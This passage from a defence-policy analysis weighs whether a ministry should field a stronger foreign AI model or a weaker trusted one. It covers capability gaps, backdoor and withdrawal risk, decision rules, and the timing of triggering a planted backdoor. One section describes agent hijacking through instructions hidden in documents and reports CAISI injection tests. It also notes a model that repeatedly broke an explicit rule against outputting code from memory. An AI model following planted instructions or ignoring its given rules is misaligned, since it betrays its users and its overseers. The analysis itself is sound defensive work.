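| 24 hours | 50% | 32% | 18% |

The gap in success rates is largest on long tasks. But even on 15-minute tasks, the model eight months behind fails about five times as often as the leader, which matters if a unit runs thousands of them a day without anyone checking. Mozilla suggests that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks under eight hours. That is reasonable when a person reviews the work and can redo it, but not when one failure would be serious.

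### Where the gap decides the outcome

A capability gap matters most when two sides are racing and a slightly better model can do something the weaker one can't do at all. Finding unknown software flaws is the clearest case. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A state limited to a model several months older would have found fewer, and an opponent with the better model could have found the ones it missed.

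Finding flaws only helps a defender that can fix them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that leading models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. They add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A ministry with those problems would gain more from fixing them than from six months of AI progress, while one whose networks are in good order has more to lose from a weaker model.

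Attackers don't get the full benefit of a better model either. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model exaggerated findings and invented results, so people had to check its work, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

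Fast planning against an opponent is probably also sensitive to the gap, because the quality of a plan depends on how the opponent responds. There is much less evidence for this than for cyber. The Last Ones tests whether a model can follow a long plan, but nobody on the simulated network fights back. A better plan also helps little if orders take six hours to reach the units.

For many other tasks, data and equipment matter more than the model. Ukrainian drone makers fit small vision models to cheap onboard chips so that a drone can stay on its target after jamming cuts the radio link. The camera, the chip and recent footage from the front largely determine how well this works. Forecasting demand for spare parts depends on accurate stock records. The model matters somewhat more for summarising intercepted messages. Most current models can summarise clear text, but a stronger one may be better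 at handling slang and poor transcription, or at connecting two messages sent days apart.

A ministry can check which case it is in by running both models on the same real task, then improving something other than the model, such as the data or the connection to its other systems. If better data raises the trusted model's success rate by 15 points and switching models raises it by 3, poor data is limiting the unit more than the capability gap is.

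### Resistance to manipulation

Military models often read text that an enemy wrote, which exposes them to agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's. For example, an agent sorting captured files might find an instruction to send its other files to an outside address. Unlike a backdoor, this attack doesn't require tampering with the model, so even a model with perfect provenance can be vulnerable.

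Measurements of capability should include resistance to hijacking, because a model that does excellent work until someone tries to mislead it is a poor military model. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

Later results are better for Chinese models. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, but it is still more relevant to a ministry, because an intelligence service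 would write new attacks and could practise them on its own copy of an open-weight model.

CAISI ran the American models in that comparison with their suppliers' safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. Part of the American models' advantage may therefore come from filters around the models, and a ministry with an open-weight model could add its own filters.

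GLM-5.3 showed a related weakness without any attacker. Pogorelec reports that in one of Irregular's tests, researchers explicitly told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A test that scored only the answers would have counted those runs as successes. A unit that gives an agent rules about which systems it may touch needs to score separately whether the agent follows them.

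Hijackings also need to be counted separately from ordinary failures, because they can do far more harm. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and the enemy has planted instructions in 200 of them. If 24 per cent of the attacks succeed against the stronger model and 2 per cent against the trusted one, the enemy hijacks the stronger model 48 times and the trusted one 4 times. These rates are invented, but they have the same twelvefold ratio CAISI found in 2025. The stronger model could complete 50 more tasks and still be the worse choice if a single hijacking exposed the position of a headquarters.

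## A rule for when the weaker trusted model is the better choice

The trusted model is the better choice when the benefit a ministry gives up by using it is smaller than the extra risk the stronger model would bring. The ministry can compare the two directly if it puts the capability gap and the three risks on the same scale.

### Building the rule

Let $B_S$ and $B_T$ be the benefits of the stronger model and the trusted model over a fixed period, such as a year. Benefits and losses are measured in the same unit, such as millions of pounds.

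The extra risk has two main parts. The first is tampering. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the chances that each model contains a backdoor, $u$ the chance that someone triggers a backdoor if there is one, and $L$ the loss if they do. The second is withdrawal. Let $W_S$ and $W_T$ be the withdrawal risks and $M$ the loss if the model disappears when the force needs it. The ministry should field the trusted model when

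$$B_S - B_T < (p_S - p_T)\,u\,L + (W_S - W_T)\,M$$

The tampering term resembles the formula "threat times vulnerability times consequence", which American homeland-security officials have used for terrorism. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), vulnerability in that formula is a conditional probability. Likewise, $u$ is conditional on the backdoor already existing, so an analyst who includes the chance of tampering in $u$ counts it twice.

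These numbers are invented. Suppose the benefit is 100 for the more capable model and 80 for the trusted one, a difference of 20. The probability of tampering is 4 per cent for the more capable model and 1 per cent for the trusted one, in line with the earlier estimates for a foreign model that has passed a weak test and for a domestic model. The chance of use is 20 per cent. The probability of withdrawal is 10 per cent for the more capable model and 2 per cent for the trusted one, and the loss from withdrawal is 100.

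| Loss from a triggered backdoor | Tampering term | Withdrawal term | Added risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 8 | 14 | Stronger model |
| 2,000 | 12 | 8 | 20 | Equal |
| 5,000 | 30 | 8 | 38 | Trusted model |

The break-even loss is therefore 2,000. If testing lowers the stronger model's tampering probability to 1 per cent, the same as the trusted model's, the tampering term disappears. Only the 8 for withdrawal remains, so the stronger model is the better choice however large the loss from a backdoor. This assumes the ministry tests only the stronger model. If the same test also lowers the trusted model's probability from 1 to 0.2 per cent, a difference of 0.8 percentage points remains and the break-even loss is 7,500.

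Exposure risk is a third term of the same form, the difference between the two models' chances of exposure multiplied by the loss if it happens. If the chance is 5 per cent for the stronger model and 1 per cent for the trusted one, and the loss is 50, this term adds 2 to the stronger model's risk and lowers the break-even loss to about 1,670.

Any of these terms can be negative. If an ally hosts the trusted model and the stronger one is a file downloaded from a company in a rival country, the withdrawal probabilities might be reversed. The withdrawal term then favours the stronger model, and the break-even loss (ignoring exposure) rises from 2,000 to about 4,670. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to include the risk of losing access in national risk registers and procurement terms, which would at least make officials estimate the withdrawal term.

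The rule also leaves out the option of using no model. The trusted model has a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor and a 2 per cent chance of withdrawal, so its expected loss is $0.002L + 2$. Once $L$ exceeds 39,000, this loss is more than the 80 the model contributes. In this example, the stronger model is best when $L$ is below 2,000, the trusted model is best between 2,000 and 39,000, and using neither is best above 39,000.

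### Three uses

The table below keeps the same probabilities and changes only the benefit and the losses, which are again invented.

| Use | Benefit given up | Loss from a triggered backdoor | Loss from withdrawal | Added risk | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planning | 5 | 200 | 20 | 2.8 | Stronger model |
| Air-defence support | 40 | 5,000 | 150 | 42 | Trusted model, narrowly |
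| Nuclear warning | 20 | 100,000 | 500 | 640 | Trusted model, if any |

When a bad supply plan sends the wrong parts to the wrong depot, somebody usually notices within days. Planners can also return to their old software if the model becomes unavailable. China may have reasoned similarly. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, cites reports that China has used DeepSeek's models in military hospitals and soldier training, and suggests that these are low-risk places to experiment before using the models in combat.

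The air defence case is close enough that a small change in the estimates reverses the answer. If the chance of use is 15 per cent instead of 20, the added risk falls to 34.5 and the stronger model becomes the better choice. An officer who checks each recommendation would reduce the loss, but probably not by much in a real attack. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most useful when decisions are fast and communications are down, but that these are also the conditions in which models are most fragile and operators trust them too readily.

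For nuclear warning, the trusted model is much better than the stronger one, but its expected loss is still 210. If its benefit is 80, as in the first example, the ministry should use neither model. A person's judgement is also worth more here than in the other two cases. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Even a model with no backdoor could have made things worse by writing him a fluent explanation of why an attack with only five missiles made sense.

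### Why the worst loss matters more than the average one

In the first example, the difference between the models' tampering terms comes from an event with a 0.6 per cent probability. In the other 99.4 per cent of cases, the stronger model is visibly better, and a unit could be satisfied with it for years. The unit would learn almost nothing about $L$ from the model's average performance over that time.

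The same problem arises when the ministry estimates the loss itself. Suppose a triggered backdoor would cause a loss of 1,000 in nine cases out of ten and 41,000 in the tenth. An analyst who enters the most likely figure, 1,000, will choose the stronger model. But the expected loss is 5,000, which makes the trusted model the better choice. More than four-fifths of that expected loss comes from the one bad case, so it is more useful to work out how bad that case could get than to refine the estimate for the typical one.

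Expected values may also understate the problem. An insurer can average out its results over thousands of sensible gambles, but a state that loses its air force on the first day of a war can't try again, so it has reason to accept a somewhat lower expected value to avoid that outcome.

### One model across a whole force

The loss $L$ has to cover every unit that uses the model. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this the aggregate damage potential, meaning the harm all the identical systems could do before a person can step in. He points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but copies of one program can. He warns that this could lead to "mass fratricide."

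In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. Small Wars Journal notes that the failure was in one battery's identification system, but a similar failure today would repeat at every node running the same AI model.

Sharing a model makes failures cluster but doesn't change their expected number. If 100 units each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, one fails on average either way. With independent models, usually none, one or two units fail, and their neighbours can cover for them. With a shared model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fail and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail together, leaving no neighbour to cover for them. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of failed units, so that one failure causes a loss of 1 and 100 failures cause a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is then about 2 with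 independent models and 100 with a shared one.

This can make the better choice depend on the size of the deployment. Suppose the first example, at its break-even loss of 2,000, describes ten units. If benefits and withdrawal losses grow in proportion to the number of units but the loss from a backdoor grows with its square, the stronger model is better for fewer than ten units and the trusted model is better for more. So a successful trial of the stronger model with one battalion can be a bad argument for giving it to the whole army, even if the trial was the right decision.

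Adding more units that share a model doesn't spread the risk either, because a bad update or a universal attack affects all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves for financial firms that this shared risk doesn't shrink as the number of AI agents grows.

Using several models helps, though less than the arithmetic above suggests, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at incoming missiles, and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a version that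 passed a first screening of 200 cases. The team then ran all 48 versions on a million random inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped a lot, since a single version failed 387 times on average and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

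Buying better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all pairs of models agree more often than chance when both are wrong, and that accurate models do so more than inaccurate ones. The ministry can measure this overlap for its own candidates with the method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong. A second model adds more when that share is lower.

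These results concern unintentional errors. A second model should protect better against tampering, because a backdoor planted by one supplier's engineer won't normally appear in another supplier's model. The exception is when the two models share an origin. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects in a large model may pass unnoticed to every model distilled from it. Two models with different national names could then offer little more protection than one if both were distilled from the same model.

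Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people are too quick to judge shared algorithms dangerous by comparing them to a farm that plants a single crop. Their main case is hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Air defence has no such limit, because every battery can fail at once. But their point that problems are easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to examine also applies to air defence. A ministry with ten good testers might do better to test one model thoroughly than five models badly.

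### When nobody knows the probabilities

The obvious objection to the rule is that nobody can know these probabilities. The 4 per cent figure rests on judgement, and the chance that a rival would use a backdoor depends on a war that hasn't happened.

Economists have argued about this kind of problem since 1921, when Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a number on the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from Jon Elster. A political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody should act on that number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. A briefing that gives a tampering risk of 4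 per cent with no range would be an example.

Milton Friedman took the opposite view, that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to everything, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors. He is right that an implied probability may not reflect any actual estimate. But the ministry has to choose between the models, so it may as well work out which probability its choice implies.

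Break-even analysis does this by starting with the threshold. IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* describes how security analysts calculate the lowest threat probability at which a measure pays for itself, then ask whether the actual probability is higher. In the first example, with a backdoor loss of 5,000, the trusted model is better if its tampering risk is more than 1.2 percentage points below the stronger model's. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 6 points. An intelligence officer who can't say whether the difference is 2 or 4 points may still be confident that it is above 1.2.

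Sometimes the ministry cannot do even that and has only a range for the risk, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Suppose the stronger model's tampering risk is between 0.5 and 20 per cent, the range that remained after a weak test in the earlier estimate, and the trusted model's is 1 per cent. For a backdoor loss of 200, the threshold is 30 points. No value in the range reaches it, so the stronger model is the better choice. For a loss of 5,000, the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't show which model is better.

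Even a larger loss would not make the trusted model the better choice across the whole range, because at the low end the stronger model is less likely to contain a backdoor. To make a solid case for the trusted model, the ministry also needs better evidence about that model. If inspection brought its risk down to 0.1 per cent, it would be the better choice throughout the range for any loss above 15,000.

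### Worst-case rules

When a range of probabilities doesn't settle the choice, a ministry may want a rule that doesn't need them. The oldest such rule is maximin, which Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Under maximin, the ministry identifies the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

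The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option's result falls short of what the best choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. Energy planners use this rule and call it Least Worst Regret, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022).

The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example, with the regret in brackets.

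| | Nothing goes wrong | A rival triggers a backdoor in the stronger model | A war goes badly with either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 100 (0) | −900 (980) | −5,000 (0) |
| Trusted model | 80 (20) | 80 (0) | −5,010 (10) |

Maximin selects the stronger model because its worst result, −5,000, is slightly better than the trusted model's −5,010. That is a silly reason to accept the backdoor. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* identifies this as a general flaw in rules based only on the worst result, because the disaster scenario determines the choice even when the choice barely changes the outcome of that scenario. Minimax regret selects the trusted model, whose largest regret is 20, compared with 980 for the stronger model.

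Minimax regret can also favour splitting the force between the two models. Manski gives a formula for the split that minimises the largest regret. Without the war column, it assigns the trusted model to 98 per cent of units. This lowers the largest regret only from 20 to 19.6, so running two systems is hardly worthwhile here. The split moves towards half and half as the two possible mistakes become similar in size. The formula assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of units, which is doubtful because units using the same model can fail together.

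A third rule uses only the most pessimistic end of the range of probabilities. With the stronger model's tampering risk at 20 per cent and a backdoor loss of 1,000, its expected value is 50, against 76 for the trusted model, so the rule favours the trusted model. A forum post, *Knightian uncertainty*, objects that someone who follows this rule treats unknown chances as if an enemy controlled them, yet will take huge gambles on known ones. Treating unknown chances this way is more reasonable in military use, because a rival may choose when to trigger a backdoor. But the rival doesn't control whether an engineer planted one years ago, so pessimism is more justified for $u$ than for $p_S$.

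### Falling behind has a worst case too

Worst-case rules can favour either model, depending on how large a loss someone imagines from each disaster, although people usually invoke them in favour of caution, which here seems to mean the trusted model. Suppose the stronger model would help to contain the war in the third column, so that its result there is −2,000 instead of −5,000. Maximin and minimax regret now both favour the stronger model. If the loss from the backdoor then rises to 10,000, both favour the trusted model. Neither change depends on how likely the war or the backdoor is.

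The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* also objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* finds that American officials thought this way after the attacks of September 2001, focusing on worst cases and neglecting how likely they were. Domestic security spending rose by more than a trillion dollars over a decade, an increase the study judges excessive.

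Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but defends it in special cases. His conditions, taken partly from the philosopher John Rawls, are that there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could have an unacceptable outcome. Nuclear warning meets these conditions quite well if the existing system already works, since the benefit of a slightly faster assessment is small compared with the harm a false alarm could do. Defending networks against an opponent with a better model meets them poorly, because the gains from using the stronger model matter a great deal there.

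It is better to include the danger of falling behind in the rule with a probability, like everything else. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that using the weaker model makes the state lose a war it would otherwise have won, at a loss of 20,000. That raises the benefit given up by 20, to 40. At a backdoor loss of 5,000, the added risk is still 38, so the stronger model is now slightly better, whereas the trusted one was clearly better before.

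The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, asserts in a January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. That may be right for many tasks, but the strategy doesn't estimate either risk, and it applies the deadline to every level of the force even though the potential losses differ enormously between levels. War on the Rocks objects that the deadline leaves too little time for evaluation, and that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has identified how it fails. If so, the deadline raises the stronger model's estimated risk and lowers its benefit.

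## When a rival can exploit either choice

The break-even rule treats the chances of tampering and of being outmatched as fixed. That works for facts already settled, such as whether an engineer planted a backdoor three years ago, but not for anything a rival can still decide. A rival that knows which model the state fields can invest in better models of its own if the state chose the weaker one, or in subverting the state's model if it chose the stronger one.

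The table gives the state's loss in each case, in invented numbers.

| | Rival invests in outperforming | Rival invests in subversion |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | 40 | 10 |
| Stronger model | 10 | 70 |

Suppose the ministry's analysts put the chance of subversion at 20 per cent. The trusted model's expected loss is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34, and the stronger model's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22, so the ministry fields the stronger model. The rival notices, moves its whole budget into subversion, and the state loses 70. The analysts' estimate may have been right when they made it, but the ministry's choice changed the rival's plans.

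### What secrecy is worth

If the rival can see the state's choice before investing, the state loses 40 with the trusted model and 70 with the stronger one, so the trusted model is the better choice.

The state can do better if the rival has to guess. Let $t$ be the probability that the ministry relies on the trusted model. The expected loss is

$$40t + 10(1-t) = 10 + 30t$$

if the rival invests in outperforming it, and

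$$10t + 70(1-t) = 70 - 60t$$

if the rival invests in subversion. Raising $t$ makes the first loss bigger and the second smaller, so the worse of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $t = 2/3$. Both are then 30, and the rival gains nothing by switching from one investment to the other.

The ministry could even publish the two-thirds figure. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a side does no worse by announcing its odds, which follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. But the ministry must keep the result of the draw secret. If the rival learns it in time, the state loses 40 two-thirds of the time and 70 the rest, an average of 50, which is worse than openly choosing the trusted model.

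So the ministry needs to know how well it can keep the secret. If the chance of a leak is $\ell$, the expected loss is $30 + 20\ell$, which is below 40 only when $\ell$ is less than one half. Randomising is therefore worthwhile only if the secret is more likely than not to hold until the rival has committed its money. That is hard to ensure when thousands of people will use the model for years, under contracts that legislators and journalists can read.

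There is some evidence from real models on how much it helps a defender to keep its choice of model secret. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. The attacker alters an image in ways that people can't see but that cause the model to misclassify it. Without access to the defender's model, it prepares these changes on a stand-in. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and one hardened against such attacks, which is slightly less accurate on normal images. Attacks generally worked better when the stand-in matched the defender's choice.

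For one attack on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the measured error rates were:

| | Attacker practises on an ordinary model | Attacker practises on a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses a hardened model | 30% | 36% |
| Defender uses an ordinary model | 58% | 35% |

The best strategy was to use the ordinary model about 22 per cent of the time, although it is generally much weaker under attack. But keeping the choice of model secret reduced the error rate by only 0.34 percentage points. Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and never by more than about one percentage point.

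The gains are small because the hardened model does almost equally well whatever the attacker practises on. In the invented game, by contrast, the trusted model's loss changes by 30 depending on what the rival does and the stronger model's by 60, so the rival loses much more by guessing wrong. Before a ministry spends heavily on hiding its choice, it should estimate how much its losses depend on what the rival knows.

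### Splitting the force in the open

A ministry that can't keep its choice of model secret can split its forces instead. Suppose it openly gives the trusted model to two-thirds of its units and the stronger model to the rest. If losses are proportional to each model's share, the state loses 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 10 = 30 when the rival outperforms the trusted units, and 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 70 = 30 when the rival subverts the stronger model. This matches the expected loss from the secret draw without requiring secrecy.

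Supply depots might fit this assumption, because a bad forecast at one depot does little harm at the others. An air-defence network might not, because aircraft may be able to pass through a sector whose model has failed and then bomb anything behind it. If they can, the failure of a third of the force is as bad as the failure of all of it. The rival would then subvert the stronger model and the state would lose 70, compared with 40 if every unit had used the trusted model.

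Most forces are probably somewhere in between. Let $f$ be the harm from subverting one-third of the force, as a share of the extra harm from subverting all of it. The split force's loss is $10 + 60f$, so it does better than an all-trusted force when $f$ is below one half. A ministry could use a wargame to get a rough estimate of $f$, but it can't get even a rough estimate of most of the other numbers in this decision.

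The split also depends on attacks against one model not working on the other. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks carry over strongly between vision systems whose parts have become robust in similar ways, and only weakly between systems without this similarity. Hardening both models with the same method could therefore undo some of the benefit of having two.

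### When a rival would use a planted trigger

A rival with a working backdoor still has to decide when to use it. If it waits for a war, someone may find the backdoor first, but if it uses the backdoor in a minor dispute, it probably can't use it again. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a simple model of this decision for anyone who holds a secret way into an opponent's computers.

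Their model has three main quantities. The stakes, $s$, are what the holder would gain by acting now. The holder knows today's stakes but only the likelihood of future ones. Stealth, $S$, is the chance that the resource still works next year if the holder uses it now. Persistence, $P$, is the chance that it still works next year if the holder leaves it alone.

The holder's best policy is to pick a threshold $T$ and act whenever the stakes reach it. Let $G(T)$ be the average gain when it acts, and let $w$ be the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The resource is then worth

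$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{1 - wP + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w\,(P-S)}$$

The numerator is the average gain per year while the resource works. The denominator grows as the resource becomes less likely to survive. Raising the threshold means using the resource less often and saving it for occasions that matter more.

In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, $w$ is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. The middle columns below give their results. The stakes in international crises are more uneven than die rolls, so the last two columns apply the same formula to stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which they suggest as an alternative.

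| Persistence | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 6 | Value | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 32 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7.7 | 16 | 32.0 |
| 70% | 2 | 5.3 | 8 | 17.7 |
| 40% | 1 | 4.3 | 4 | 13.2 |

Replacing a model lowers the persistence of any backdoor that disappears with the old model. If nothing else would remove the backdoor, a 60 per cent chance of replacement each year reduces its persistence from 100 to 40 per cent. In the die example, a rival that would have waited for a 4 now acts at once, whatever the stakes. In the example with lopsided stakes, the rival still waits, but for a gain of 4 instead of 16.

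Planned replacement of the model mostly benefits the ministry. It makes a backdoor less valuable, so a rival has less reason to plant one and is more likely to use it when the forces can recover. But if a replacement is due during a crisis, a rival that knows the date has a reason to strike before it. Hiding the date may therefore matter more than hiding the model's name.

The 30-day target in the US Department of War's strategy would make persistence very low for a backdoor confined to one version. Officials must also report deployment speed for the department's leading AI projects every month, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), so the pressure to replace models is continuous. But a rival can still get a backdoor into the next version, either through poisoned text in its training data or through an engineer who plants the backdoor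 again. Axelrod and Iliev count insiders among the resources their model covers. A force that replaces its models quickly should expect a patient rival to prefer insiders and poisoned data to a backdoor in a single version.

Stealth has the opposite effect to persistence. In another of their examples, with persistence at 80 per cent, raising stealth from 10 to 70 per cent lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is an example of stealthy sabotage. It sped some centrifuges up in short bursts instead of destroying them, hid the change from the control panel and escaped detection for 17 months. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly worse code could work in the same way, and a rival might use it every day in peacetime. A backdoor that blinds a radar network would be noticed once used, so the rival would save it. Years of good service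 are therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor of the second kind.

Israel faced this decision in 2024 with the explosive pagers it had secretly supplied to Hezbollah. According to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, Israel discovered on 11 September that some of the devices had gone to Iran for inspection. Its leaders met on 16 September to discuss a response, and the pagers exploded the next day. A US official quoted in Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) called it "a use it or lose it moment". The Jerusalem Post disputes that fear of exposure was the only reason and reports that Israel chose the timing carefully. Both accounts fit the model, in which a drop in persistence or a rise in the stakes can trigger use.

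### Rehearsal against open weights

A rival can exploit an open-weight model without a backdoor by downloading the weights and testing inputs until it finds some that reliably fool the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of the security of fully transparent models, notes that attacks developed with access to the weights can outperform the best attacks developed without it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measured how much keeping the weights secret protected a detector already in use. Attackers who had its exact weights could get malware past it 90 per cent of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. Attackers who had only a look-alike, trained on the same kind of data from a different random start, succeeded 35 per cent of the time. But attackers who trained several look-alikes and searched for changes that fooled all of them came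 close to the success rate of those with the real weights.

Evidence from driving software suggests that fine-tuning a ministry's copy of a model may not protect it from attacks a rival has practised on another copy. *Beyond Crash* (2026) developed visual patches that hijack one driving model, then tested them on two versions of another model with a different internal design, including one version that had further training. By the study's main measure, the attack worked every time. The source and target models used the same type of image network, so a bigger change might have given more protection, but military fine-tuning is usually a small change.

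Replacing the model often should also help, because the rival loses the benefit of what it has learned. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* analyses a defender who periodically rearranges real systems and decoys. The attacker's chance of having identified the real systems after time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ is the attacker's learning rate, and each rearrangement resets that chance to zero. If a rival has an even chance of finding a working attack on a model within six months (an invented figure), its chance is 11 per cent when the model is replaced after a month and 75 per cent when it is replaced after a year. But this assumes that nothing learned about the old model works on the new one, and the driving experiment casts doubt on that assumption.

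*Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that attacks prepared on hardened image models carry over to other models better than attacks prepared on ordinary image models. An ally that publishes a hardened open-weight model may therefore make it easier for a rival to prepare attacks on models the ally has not published.

A domestic model whose weights never leave the ministry gives the rival much less to practise on. A hosted foreign model falls in between. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling such models. A rival that can do this can presumably also build a stand-in to practise on, although the results for malware suggest that a single stand-in would be a poor substitute for the weights.

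### Getting inside an allied or domestic developer

If the state relies on an ally's developer, a rival can attack the developer instead of the state. In May 2026 an automated worm reached the French company Mistral, an obvious supplier for European ministries. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to a compromised outside software package and a developer's affected device. For about three hours, download sites offered altered versions of the software kits that customers install to connect to Mistral's models. The Python version collected passwords and keys from Linux machines that ran it. The JavaScript version didn't work because it called a missing file.

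Mistral found no impact on its wider infrastructure, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with its models. The weak point was the software around the models, which runs on customers' own machines, so a ministry could have clean weights and still install a compromised software kit.

TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories, including code for training and fine-tuning, and offered them for about $25,000. Mistral said its core systems and user data were unaffected. An intelligence service could easily afford to buy the code. It couldn't use the training code to change a model, but it could learn where the training data comes from and which checks the data goes through.

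The remaining route is to recruit an insider. There appears to be no public case of a state recruiting an engineer to alter a military model, so the concern is based on how much one person can access. In the same month, according to Sophos, TeamPCP compromised a single GitHub employee's device and used it to copy roughly 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. That employee was a victim, but a willing helper would have had the same access and more time.

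Either a small domestic developer or a large company could be the easier target. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of recruiting any given engineer (invented again), its chance of recruiting at least one is about 10 per cent at a small developer where ten people can alter the model, and 87 per cent at a large company where 200 can. But the large company can divide the work so that no one person controls the data, the weights and the tests, whereas the small one may have a single engineer who handles all three. And if the small developer's main customer is the armed forces, the rival knows that tampering would affect them.

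### Spreading false doubt

A rival can also damage a good model's reputation. In the game above, suppose the state uses the stronger model and the rival has invested in outperforming it, so the state loses only 10. If the rival then spreads a false rumour of a backdoor and the state switches to the trusted model, the state's loss rises to 40, and the rival gains 30 without tampering with either model.

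The best-documented recent case of this tactic followed the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. French intelligence concluded that defence attachés in China's embassies had tried to turn buyers against the French Rafale fighter jet, according to the Associated Press' *China undermines Rafale fighter jet sales, says France* (2025). They particularly targeted Indonesia, which had already ordered some of the jets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes mislabelled photographs of supposedly downed Rafales and video-game clips passed off as combat footage.

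Indonesia didn't halt its Rafale purchase, but in October it confirmed that it was buying 42 Chinese J-10s. Its defence ministry had earlier said it would consider reports of how the J-10 performed in the conflict. The commission thinks some of those reports may have come from the disinformation campaign, but it can't show that they changed the decision. It also had to correct its first account of the affair.

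A rival could probably spread doubt about an AI model more easily than about a jet, because no scanner can certify that a model has no backdoors. One confirmed backdoor in a military model would make this easier still, because many clean models could then look dangerous too. An Israeli agent quoted by Fortune (2024) described a similar reaction to the pager attack in Lebanon, saying that people were afraid to turn on their air conditioners the next day.

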